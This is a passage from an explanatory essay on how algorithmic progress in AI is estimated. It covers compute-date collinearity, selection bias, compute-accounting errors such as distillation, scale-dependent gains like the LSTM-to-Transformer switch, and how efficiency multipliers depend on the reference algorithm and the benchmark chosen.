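Let ρ be the correlation between log C and the date. Compared with a dataset in which compute and date are unrelated, the variance of the estimated γ is larger by a factor of

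1/(1 − ρ²).

This "variance inflation" is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 25 at 0.98. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so it becomes 2.3 times as wide at 0.9 and 5 times as wide at 0.98. To make up for a correlation of 0.98, a researcher would need 25 times as many models.

The uncertainty about g is even larger, and lopsided, because g equals the slope divided by γ, minus c. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* calculates it this way. In the example above, algorithmic progress is 10× a year if γ is 0.59, but it could be anywhere from 4.5× to 37× if γ is up to 0.15 higher or lower.

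Ho and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their regression, since bigger training runs and new algorithms arrived together. They also had trouble separating improvements in how efficiently models use parameters from improvements in how efficiently they use data. Neither estimated rate of improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero. When they refitted the equation to resampled data, one rate tended to rise as the other fell, and only the combined rate was reasonably stable.

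A broader dataset contains more variation. Among the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues analysed, those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. But the answer then depends on which models the researcher includes. Mertens and colleagues convert the effect of release date into a compute factor with the formula

factor = 10^(effect of date / effect of a tenfold increase in compute).

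For the whole sample, this gives the 7.5× that they report as progress shared by the field. Putting their regression coefficients for narrower samples into the same formula gives 2.2× for major developers alone, 1.7× for the half of those developers' models with less compute, and 51× for the half with more. Each half has only 61 models, so the last two figures are very imprecise, but most of the spread comes from dividing by different estimates of the effect of compute.

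Such datasets also provide little evidence about whether A and C multiply. Testing this would require models with unusual combinations of methods and compute, such as 2014 methods with 2024 compute, and hardly anybody trains those.

### Selection bias

Estimating γ from off-trend models is safe only if they are off the trend for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is unlikely, because laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Companies do work in roughly that order, since they run experiments at various scales and find out which ideas work before committing to a final run (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

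Whitfill starts from the equation of Ho and colleagues but drops its assumption that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. The note adds a term, ε, for how far a model's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for their date. By construction ε averages zero and has no correlation with the date. To keep the algebra short, the note considers only the data term of the scaling law, setting E to zero and treating the number of parameters as unlimited. The logarithm of the loss is then

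ln L = constant − β ln D − βg·t − βε,

where D is the number of training tokens, β the data exponent and g the growth rate of data efficiency. A researcher can observe L, D and t but not ε, and so fits the equation without its last term.

Econometricians call this an omitted-variable problem. If ε is unrelated to D, leaving ε out only adds noise. But if laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, loss falls for two reasons as D rises, and the regression attributes both to D. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimate of g too low. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the errors are reversed.

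Whitfill's theorem gives the sign of the error in the estimated g. If datasets have grown over time, more data lowers the loss, and algorithms have improved, then in a large sample the error has the opposite sign to the covariance of ln D and ε. The theorem also requires this covariance to be greater than −V, where V is the variance of ln D around its time trend.

The proof works out where the estimates of both coefficients end up as the sample grows. Writing ĝ and β̂ for the estimates and c for the growth rate of ln D, the two results combine into

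β̂ = β(1 + κ) and ĝ + c = (g + c)/(1 + κ), where κ = Cov(ln D, ε)/V.

Multiplying them gives β̂(ĝ + c) = β(g + c). The biased estimates therefore imply exactly the same trend as the true values, as two rows of the table above do, so a good fit to past progress is no evidence against the bias. A larger sample of models doesn't remove the error either. When models lie close to the trend, V is small, so even a weak link between algorithms and data can cause a large error.

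The direction of the bias is hard to know. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because data engineering and algorithmic skill tend to go together. But good algorithms also reduce the need for data. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic can release a better model with a modest dataset than xAI can with a massive one, so Anthropic has no reason to use more data if it cares only about having the leading model.

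Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes similar arguments about compute. A developer with little compute has more reason to be efficient and try risky ideas, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer a proven recipe. But experiments need compute, and many of the best-known innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of it. The essay leans towards the view that companies with more compute innovate faster. If so, the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are too low.

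Mertens and colleagues include each developer's identity in their regression, which removes lasting differences between companies but not differences between one company's models. They found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same company, and a 186-fold spread on MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark. These leftover differences leave plenty of room for selection, but they can't show whether it happens, because least-squares regression always makes them uncorrelated with compute.

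Whitfill used a simulation to see how large the bias could be. The simulated models had the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set the true exponent to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, about half of what the original study found. Whitfill then drew ε at random with a chosen correlation to ln D, fitted the usual regression, and repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend heavily on how much algorithms vary between models of the same date. Whitfill had to assume a value for that variation and advises against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

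Real data also provide a hint. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, and so avoid selection, put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression put it at 0.04. Since g is calculated by dividing the coefficient on the date by β, underestimating β by a factor of nine would inflate g by the same factor. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

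The ninefold figure is probably too high, even on Whitfill's own assumptions. The calculation behind it corrects β but not the coefficient on the date, although the theorem implies that selection distorts both. Ho and colleagues' coefficients, 0.036 for the date and 0.040 for data, give ĝ = 0.9. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, the formula above would make the true g equal to 0.10 − 0.89c, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster, so algorithms would have to have been getting worse for a decade. Selection can therefore explain only part of the gap.

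Ho and colleagues also noticed the low exponent but explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier published a curve with a much smaller exponent than that of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the two curves have nearly the same slope over much of this range, so they are hard to tell apart using this data. Ho and colleagues also considered whether setting E to zero had lowered the exponent, but including E made little difference.

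Anson Ho replied in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, calling Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He accepted that the assumption of equal efficiency was clearly false and that the true logarithmic growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×. Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different approaches all suggest it. Their agreement only partly answers Whitfill, whose objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on models developers chose to train. Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, but it didn't change the numbers much.

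### Errors in the compute figures

So far we have treated C as known. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, lists training compute and training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Researchers therefore often have to estimate C roughly.

Random errors in C don't cancel out. They blur the differences between models of the same date, so compute seems to matter less than it does, and the regression attributes more of the trend to algorithms. If the errors in log C have variance σ², and V is now the variance of log C around its trend, then

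ĝ + c = (g + c)(1 + σ²/V).

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency really grows 3× a year and compute 5×, and that models scatter around the compute trend with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If every compute figure had the 10× margin of error that Epoch AI gives its medium-confidence estimates, the regression would overestimate algorithmic progress, at about 8× a year.

A growing share of unrecorded compute distorts estimates of A more directly. If that share rose from zero to half of the true total within two years, A's estimated growth would be too high by a factor of 1.4 a year. Unpublished post-training compute could have this effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

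The omission mattered less for the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its training compute. An increase that small can't account for the gain, which came from a better method and from the extra compute o1 uses when it answers.

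Distillation is a more serious case. The usual accounting omits both the compute for training the teacher, which the DistilBERT figure left out, and the compute for running it to produce material for the student. It also omits the compute for generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, and Epoch AI leaves this out of its own figures. For Microsoft's phi-4, a relatively extreme case, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. That estimate excludes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

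The choice of accounting can turn a gain into a loss. Imagine a teacher that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student that needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a score that ordinary training reaches with 4 × 10^24. Counting only the student gives an efficiency multiplier of 4. Adding the teacher brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the multiplier down to about 0.4. If ten students share the teacher, each accounts for 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the multiplier is 2. (This ignores the cost of running the teacher.)

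Experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) support this reasoning. They used students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If the teacher already existed or would serve several students, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. If a teacher had to be trained for a single student, ordinary training was better. With enough data or compute, distillation had no advantage even when the teacher already existed.

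When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models seemed to need several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Across broader sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold saving. That is as large as many estimates of a year's algorithmic progress, so a dataset in which distilled models become more common will show rapid progress from distillation alone.

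In some published results, compute used by teacher models probably shows up as better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues say that a company's "secret sauce" may include teacher models, but they calculate compute as 6ND, which leaves out the teacher. The 50-fold fall in compute they found among major developers ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and Busbridge and colleagues list the Minitron family among those pre-trained by distillation. Microsoft, whose phi models rely heavily on synthetic data, appears to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek.

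*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimate, but this works only if developers reveal which models are distilled. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

### What would separate the two

One remedy is to estimate γ within families of models trained with the same recipe, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, so that ε is the same for every model compared. This requires a developer to release several sizes trained on the same kind of data, with known compute and without distillation from a teacher model, so the study could use only Meta's three families. The method also assumes that the γ estimated from Meta's models holds for other developers and for larger training runs.

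Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, the econometric term for something that here would change how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms. Export controls on chips don't qualify, even though governments impose them from outside, because a chip shortage also pushes developers to find more efficient methods. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery would be a better candidate if it changed the size of a training run whose recipe was already final. To use such delays, outsiders would have to know about many of them and how much compute each developer had originally planned to use.

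Random assignment, the other remedy in Whitfill's note, avoids selection altogether. An experimenter trains old and new algorithms at several levels of compute and decides which algorithm gets which budget, so a method's quality can't influence how much compute it receives. The experimenter also knows C exactly. Cost keeps most public experiments far below the scale of frontier models. Frontier developers can afford larger ones and already run scaling experiments before their final runs, but they publish few of the results.

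## How the estimate depends on training scale and the algorithm compared against

Experiments that assign compute to algorithms can also test whether the efficiency multiplier is the same at every training scale. For some of the most important changes in language modelling, it rises with compute. How fast A seems to grow over the years therefore depends on which older method the forecaster compares against.

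### A gain that varies with compute

When a developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data, the loss above the floor E, called the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute. Suppose it is

a × C^(−α) for the old method and a′ × C^(−α′) for the new one.

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines. The coefficients a and a′ set their height, and the exponents α and α′ set how steeply they fall. An old run with compute C_old matches a new run with compute C_new when

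a × C_old^(−α) = a′ × C_new^(−α′).

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old / C_new. Solving the equation for C_new gives the gain in terms of the old run's compute:

gain = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C_old^(1 − α/α′).

Solving it for C_old gives the gain in terms of the new run's compute:

gain = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C_new^(α′/α − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero in both formulas, and they reduce to the constant (a/a′)^(1/α). The curves are then parallel, and a single A is enough. If the exponents differ, the gain changes by a fixed factor with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two formulas give different factors.

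*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function of the old algorithm's compute. An effective compute calculation multiplies the compute of a new run by the gain, so it needs the gain as a function of the new algorithm's compute.

In the same paper, the estimated gain differs about tenfold depending on which algorithm's loss the other has to match. Hans Gundlach's team at MIT compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the usual network for language before Transformers. The reducible loss was about 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is training compute in FLOP. A Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP should therefore reach a reducible loss of 0.78, and an LSTM would need 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a gain of 3,200×. An LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP should reach only 1.33,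 which a Transformer should reach with 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of 340×.

| Training compute | Gain if this is the LSTM's compute | Gain if this is the Transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7× | 15× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 49× | 220× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340× | 3,200× |

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach's team first ran ablations, in which they put an older component back into a modern system and measured how much worse it performed. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with the older component.

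| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

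These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55× better, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. The team's explanation is that an old component works worse in a new design than in the one it was made for, so testing changes one at a time exaggerates the gain from each.

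The gap between the LSTM and the Transformer also widened as the models improved, from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to about 26× at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, the 2017-style Transformer had nearly the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), and the choice between SGD and AdamW made little difference to the slope.

The gain from changing how developers allocate compute also depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach's team estimated the gain from this correction without training any models, by putting Kaplan's allocation into Hoffmann's scaling law and calculating how much compute the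 better allocation would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, almost no gain around 10^19, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24, so an experiment run only at 10^19 FLOP would have missed the benefit at larger scales.

The total gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute, is 3,360×. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7× and the remaining changes for 2.6×. The first two depend on training scale, and together they make up nearly nine tenths of the total in logarithmic terms. The total gain averages 2.1× a year over the eleven years from 2012 and is within a factor of seven of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' trend implies.

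That closeness depends partly on the definition used. The 3,360× figure is calculated with the 2023 budget as the Transformer's compute. If the budget were the LSTM's compute, as in the paper's own definition, the same fits would give about a tenth as much. The budget, about 10^22 FLOP, comes from a trend line through notable models. The largest training run that year used an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at that scale the fits give about 67,000×.

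All these totals require a long extrapolation, because the LSTMs had at most about 20 million parameters and were trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. To test how much the result depends on the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents, Gundlach's team varied that difference by 25% in each direction. When they held the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Holding the coefficient a fixed instead gives 17× to 2.16 million×, but it also shifts the curve away from the measured losses, so the first method is the fairer test.

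The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25% of the difference. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a bigger worry. Removing dropout, a standard precaution against overfitting, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and little published advice exists on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes might have steepened the LSTM's curve and reduced the Transformer's advantage.

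The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. In the February essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that scale-dependent innovations can't explain this. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. This seriously limits how far the LSTM result applies to recent progress, although better data might itself change the slope.

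*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, says that scale-dependent innovations probably account for most of the improvement in pre-training loss, but that it is deeply uncertain whether the same is true of performance on real tasks. Reinforcement learning, the post-training method behind reasoning models, probably works better at scale, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward the success. But nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute, and doing so would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike the training tasks.

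### Gains that grow, shrink or reverse

Other experiments confirm that slopes can change, though mostly by less than in the LSTM comparison. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started with a shallow Transformer and added layers during training. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21, and their fit projects 2.7× at 10^25. They tuned each architecture separately and suspect that earlier studies missed such effects because those studies did not. They also trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. That is good evidence for extrapolating by one order of magnitude, but not for the projection to 10^25 FLOP, which extrapolates by about five.

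Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. The best of them sped up training by 1.4× for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion. Wen, Hall and colleagues also found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely used baseline could double its speed, so many of the published twofold gains may reflect a badly tuned baseline. Yet Chen and colleagues cite later work in which Muon, one of the optimizers tested, kept an advantage of about 40% at every scale once its settings were adjusted properly for model size. Tuning may therefore affect how a gain changes with scale as much as it affects the size of the gain.

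Filtering training data can even become harmful as compute increases. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Raw text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute, when larger models went over the text many times. Even text with the words of each document shuffled helped the larger models. The gain function for filtering therefore falls from above 1 to below 1 as compute increases.

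Mohri and colleagues project that training on all the raw text in their 240-trillion-token web collection could outperform training on text selected by a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. This is about 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, so filtering probably still helps today. But a forecaster who projects effective compute over several more orders of magnitude can't assume that every gain in the historical multiplier will last.

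### The choice of reference algorithm

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the growth rate of the efficiency multiplier A depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but using the same method. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The multiplier still grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2× when measured against ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

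The reason is in the second formula for the gain. If compute grows by a factor c each year, the gain over the old method grows by

c^(α′/α − 1),

which is more than 1 whenever the new curve is steeper. (With the rounded exponents above and compute growing 4.2× a year, this comes to 75%, so the 63% is only approximate.) Each larger run makes the LSTM look worse, and an estimate that uses LSTMs as its reference records this as algorithmic progress.

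Neither rate is wrong, but they measure different things. The first measures how quickly a developer still using LSTMs would fall behind. It doesn't measure how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, which is what a developer who already trains mixture-of-experts models wants to know. A forecaster who compares against a fixed old algorithm can measure rapid growth for years as training runs get larger, even if no one discovers a better algorithm in that time.

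The constant 2× in this example is probably wrong. Gundlach's team took it from earlier studies and left the scaling of mixtures of experts to future work. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the gain from mixtures of experts over dense models grows as a power of compute, exceeding 7× at 10^22 FLOP for the best designs. To check their formula, they trained a mixture of experts that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

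The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged. If Tian and colleagues are right, the growth measured against dense Transformers is positive. But the argument about reference algorithms still holds, because the mixture-of-experts design could itself be the reference, which would make the growth zero by definition.

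The estimate even depends on which kind of LSTM is used for comparison. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over it is less than 1. The xLSTM is too recent to represent the methods of 2012, but the comparison shows that the 352× figure is specific to a particular older network and would not apply to every network that reads text one token at a time.

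### What happens to the compute chain

Multiplying the second formula by the new run's compute gives effective compute, in units of the old method:

effective compute = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α).

The logarithm of effective compute grows α′/α times as fast as the logarithm of physical compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a change of exponent is equivalent to multiplying the growth of compute by a factor. The algorithmic multiplier A and physical compute C are therefore not independent, so a forecast that projects them separately can go wrong.

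With the LSTM and Transformer exponents, α′/α is 1.39, so if compute grows 5× a year, effective compute in LSTM units grows 9.3× a year. A forecaster who divides this by the growth of compute will attribute the remaining 1.87× to algorithmic progress, even though the algorithms haven't changed. This doesn't affect the forecast while compute keeps growing 5× a year. But if its growth slows to 1.55× a year, the rate Lifland expects by 2031, the remainder falls to 1.19×. A forecast that still assumes 1.87× will overestimate effective compute by about a factor of ten after five years at that rate. The third that Lifland added to his growth rate for innovations whose benefit grows with scale should also shrink as compute growth slows.

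This complicates the main argument for compute chains, which is that they can account for a slowdown in compute. When algorithmic gains depend on scale, a slowdown also reduces those gains, but the usual chain reduces only the compute term.

A forecaster can also count the same slope twice, by estimating the compute elasticity from recent Transformers, which have the steeper curve, and then applying it to effective compute measured against LSTMs, where the steeper curve also raises A. If capability is the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, this overstates yearly progress by 39%, even if compute growth is constant.

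Published estimates generally can't be used to detect these errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that all progress raises the intercept b of its line relating capability to compute, and leaves the slope k unchanged. If progress raised k instead, an appendix explains, the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget would be larger for larger budgets. The paper leaves the test of this, comparing gains at several budgets, for future work.

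In the extreme case, better algorithms could do nothing without more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace A × C with

capability = min(A, C) × C.

In this formula, a better algorithm raises capability only until A reaches C. After that, capability stays at C² until someone trains a larger model, so algorithm research with fixed compute would soon stop raising it. The formula is an illustration and isn't estimated from data.

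But past gains may have depended on scale because developers expected more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed compute budget while budgets have been growing several-fold a year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for such algorithms, as some academic laboratories do now.

Algorithmic progress measured at fixed compute is an uncertain guide to progress after compute stops growing. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study, compared the gain between 2017 and 2025 at the growing compute frontier with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The gain was 21,400× at the frontier and 155× at constant compute, which correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. This is a reason to expect slower progress once compute stops growing. However, runs at future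 scales might allow kinds of improvement that no one could have found at 10^18 FLOP, and the past rate at that scale is little help in predicting them.

### Whether yearly gains add up

Multiplying one year's gain by the next assumes that both still apply to the same model. Suppose developers find a better filter for web text one year and adopt distillation the next, and each makes training 5× as efficient. Even if both estimates are correct, frontier models may not be 25 times as efficient. The filter may stop helping when a larger model needs more text, and distillation doesn't improve the most capable models. Gains on a benchmark that nobody uses any more wouldn't help a forecast either.

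A gain compounds only if later frontier models can still use the technique and it still improves the scores being forecast. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction easily meet both conditions, since they become more valuable with scale, but many other techniques might not. If an estimate multiplies ten yearly gains and half of them no longer apply, it could overstate effective compute by several orders of magnitude even if each year's figure is correct.

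The most direct check is to compare models trained with today's methods and those of several years ago, using the same data and equal care. Gundlach's team did this for some of the methods. Their curves give a 2.6× gain at the 2023 budget from changes made to the Transformer since 2017, or about 17% a year. The comparison leaves out mixtures of experts, better data and post-training, so it is too narrow to show that most of the measured progress was temporary. But 17% a year is much slower than 3× a year, and supporters of the higher rates have to attribute the difference to changes that few experiments of this kind have tested.

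A new paradigm would cause the opposite problem. If a new method matched today's at current budgets but improved ten times as steeply with the logarithm of compute, a run with ten times the compute would match an old-style run with 10^10 times the compute. Effective compute would have risen by ten orders of magnitude in the old method's units, nine of them from algorithmic progress (A), but by only one in the new method's units, with no algorithmic progress. If the old method's performance levelled off below the new method's, no amount of compute would close the gap, and effective compute in old units would be infinite.

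A forecaster could avoid such numbers by making the new method the reference, but the historical growth rate of A was measured against older methods and would no longer apply. The forecaster would then have to estimate the new curve from the first few models trained with the new method.

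## How the estimate depends on the benchmark and the score chosen

An efficiency multiplier can run towards infinity without any new paradigm, if the forecaster measures it at a score that old methods can barely reach. For a performance measure m and a score s on it, the multiplier is

A(m, s) = (compute the old method needs to score s on m) / (compute the new method needs to score s on m).

Forecasters usually quote the multiplier A without naming the benchmark m or the score s it was measured at, even though the same two methods can have a multiplier of 1 on one benchmark and over 1,000 on another.

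### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022) fitted an equation to the results of about a hundred image classifiers. They found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). They also estimated the halving time separately for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, where accuracy is the share of images for which a network's first guess is right. AlexNet's accuracy is about 63%.

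| Target accuracy | Halving time | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000× |

An old network can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so switching to a newer network reduces the compute needed only moderately. Near the old network's limit, each further point of accuracy requires vastly more compute. Beyond that limit, no amount of compute is enough, and the gain is attributed entirely to algorithms.

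The fitted equation has this limit built in. It has the form

accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as before, and both terms improve with the date. Accuracy can't exceed the data factor, however much compute a developer uses. For a training set the size of AlexNet's, the coefficients put this ceiling at about 86% in 2012 and 88% in 2022. By the same coefficients, reaching 60% took about 50,000 times less compute in 2022 than in 2012, and reaching 84%, just under the old ceiling, took about 8 million times less. No budget would have taken the methods of 2012 to 88% on that training set.

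The rows differ only because the ceiling (the best attainable score) rises slowly. With a fixed ceiling, the equation would give a halving time of about eight months at every accuracy below it. But the coefficient for the rise is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 0.67-month figure is poor evidence of how fast image recognition improved. It does show that a tiny change in the ceiling can produce a very large estimated gain in efficiency.

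Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months partly because they used a low accuracy target. But Erdil and Besiroglu's own table gives less than eight months near AlexNet's accuracy, so the choice of target can explain only a little of the difference between the two papers' estimates.

The share of progress due to algorithms also depends on which two networks a researcher compares. In the same fitted equation, algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L. Because the equation is nonlinear, the split depends on the order in which one updates the compute, data and date, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over every order. Epoch AI's summary of the work puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

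### Loss and task scores

Some techniques improve task scores without changing the loss. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering does not change its parameters, so its loss on a fixed text stays the same, but it may solve many more problems. The technique's efficiency multiplier would then be 1 when measured by loss and well above 1 when measured by a mathematics test.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for techniques applied after pre-training. Where they could, they found a larger model without the technique that did no better than a smaller model with it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools through extra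 training that took about 0.1% of its original training compute. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

| Technique | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | None on translation |
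| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | About 2× on two question-answering tests |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | 43× on Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles | Almost none on two other datasets |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | 1,700× on MATH | 5× on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× in human raters' preferences | None on many language benchmarks |

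The row about looking up text shows that the estimate varies between datasets even when the score is loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. Wikitext103 and one of the two datasets with almost no gain are both scored this way.

The largest estimates are also the least reliable. On MATH, Minerva's 8-billion-parameter version beat a 540-billion-parameter model that lacked its extra training, which shows a gain of more than 67×. Davidson and colleagues raised this to 1,700× by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The same assumption gives 1.2 million× if Minerva also answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

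A large gain can also mean that compute does little for that particular test. Under the straight-line assumption, if multiplying compute by R adds p points to the score and a technique adds q points, then

gain = R^(q/p).

For instance, training a model to check mathematical solutions step by step, instead of judging only the final answer, raised scores by about 8 points. Using 200 times as much compute had raised them by 20 points, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8×. If the additional compute had raised scores by only 10 points, the same technique would have had a gain of about 70×. On a test where more compute doesn't help at all, any technique that raises the score has an infinite gain. Some tasks are impossible without the technique. A model with no access to the web can't browse it, no matter how long it is trained.

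The researchers who introduce a technique may also pick benchmarks that make it look good. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates together show that cheap techniques can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 10 to 100. That is a fair reading for the tasks tested. But one technique's gain often varies more between tasks than the typical gain varies between techniques, so a forecaster has to choose the tasks before including a technique's gain in a compute chain.

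### How far the gain from reasoning models extends

Reasoning models are a good test case, because their training was supposed to teach a general skill. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts, such as o1. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its actual pre-training compute.

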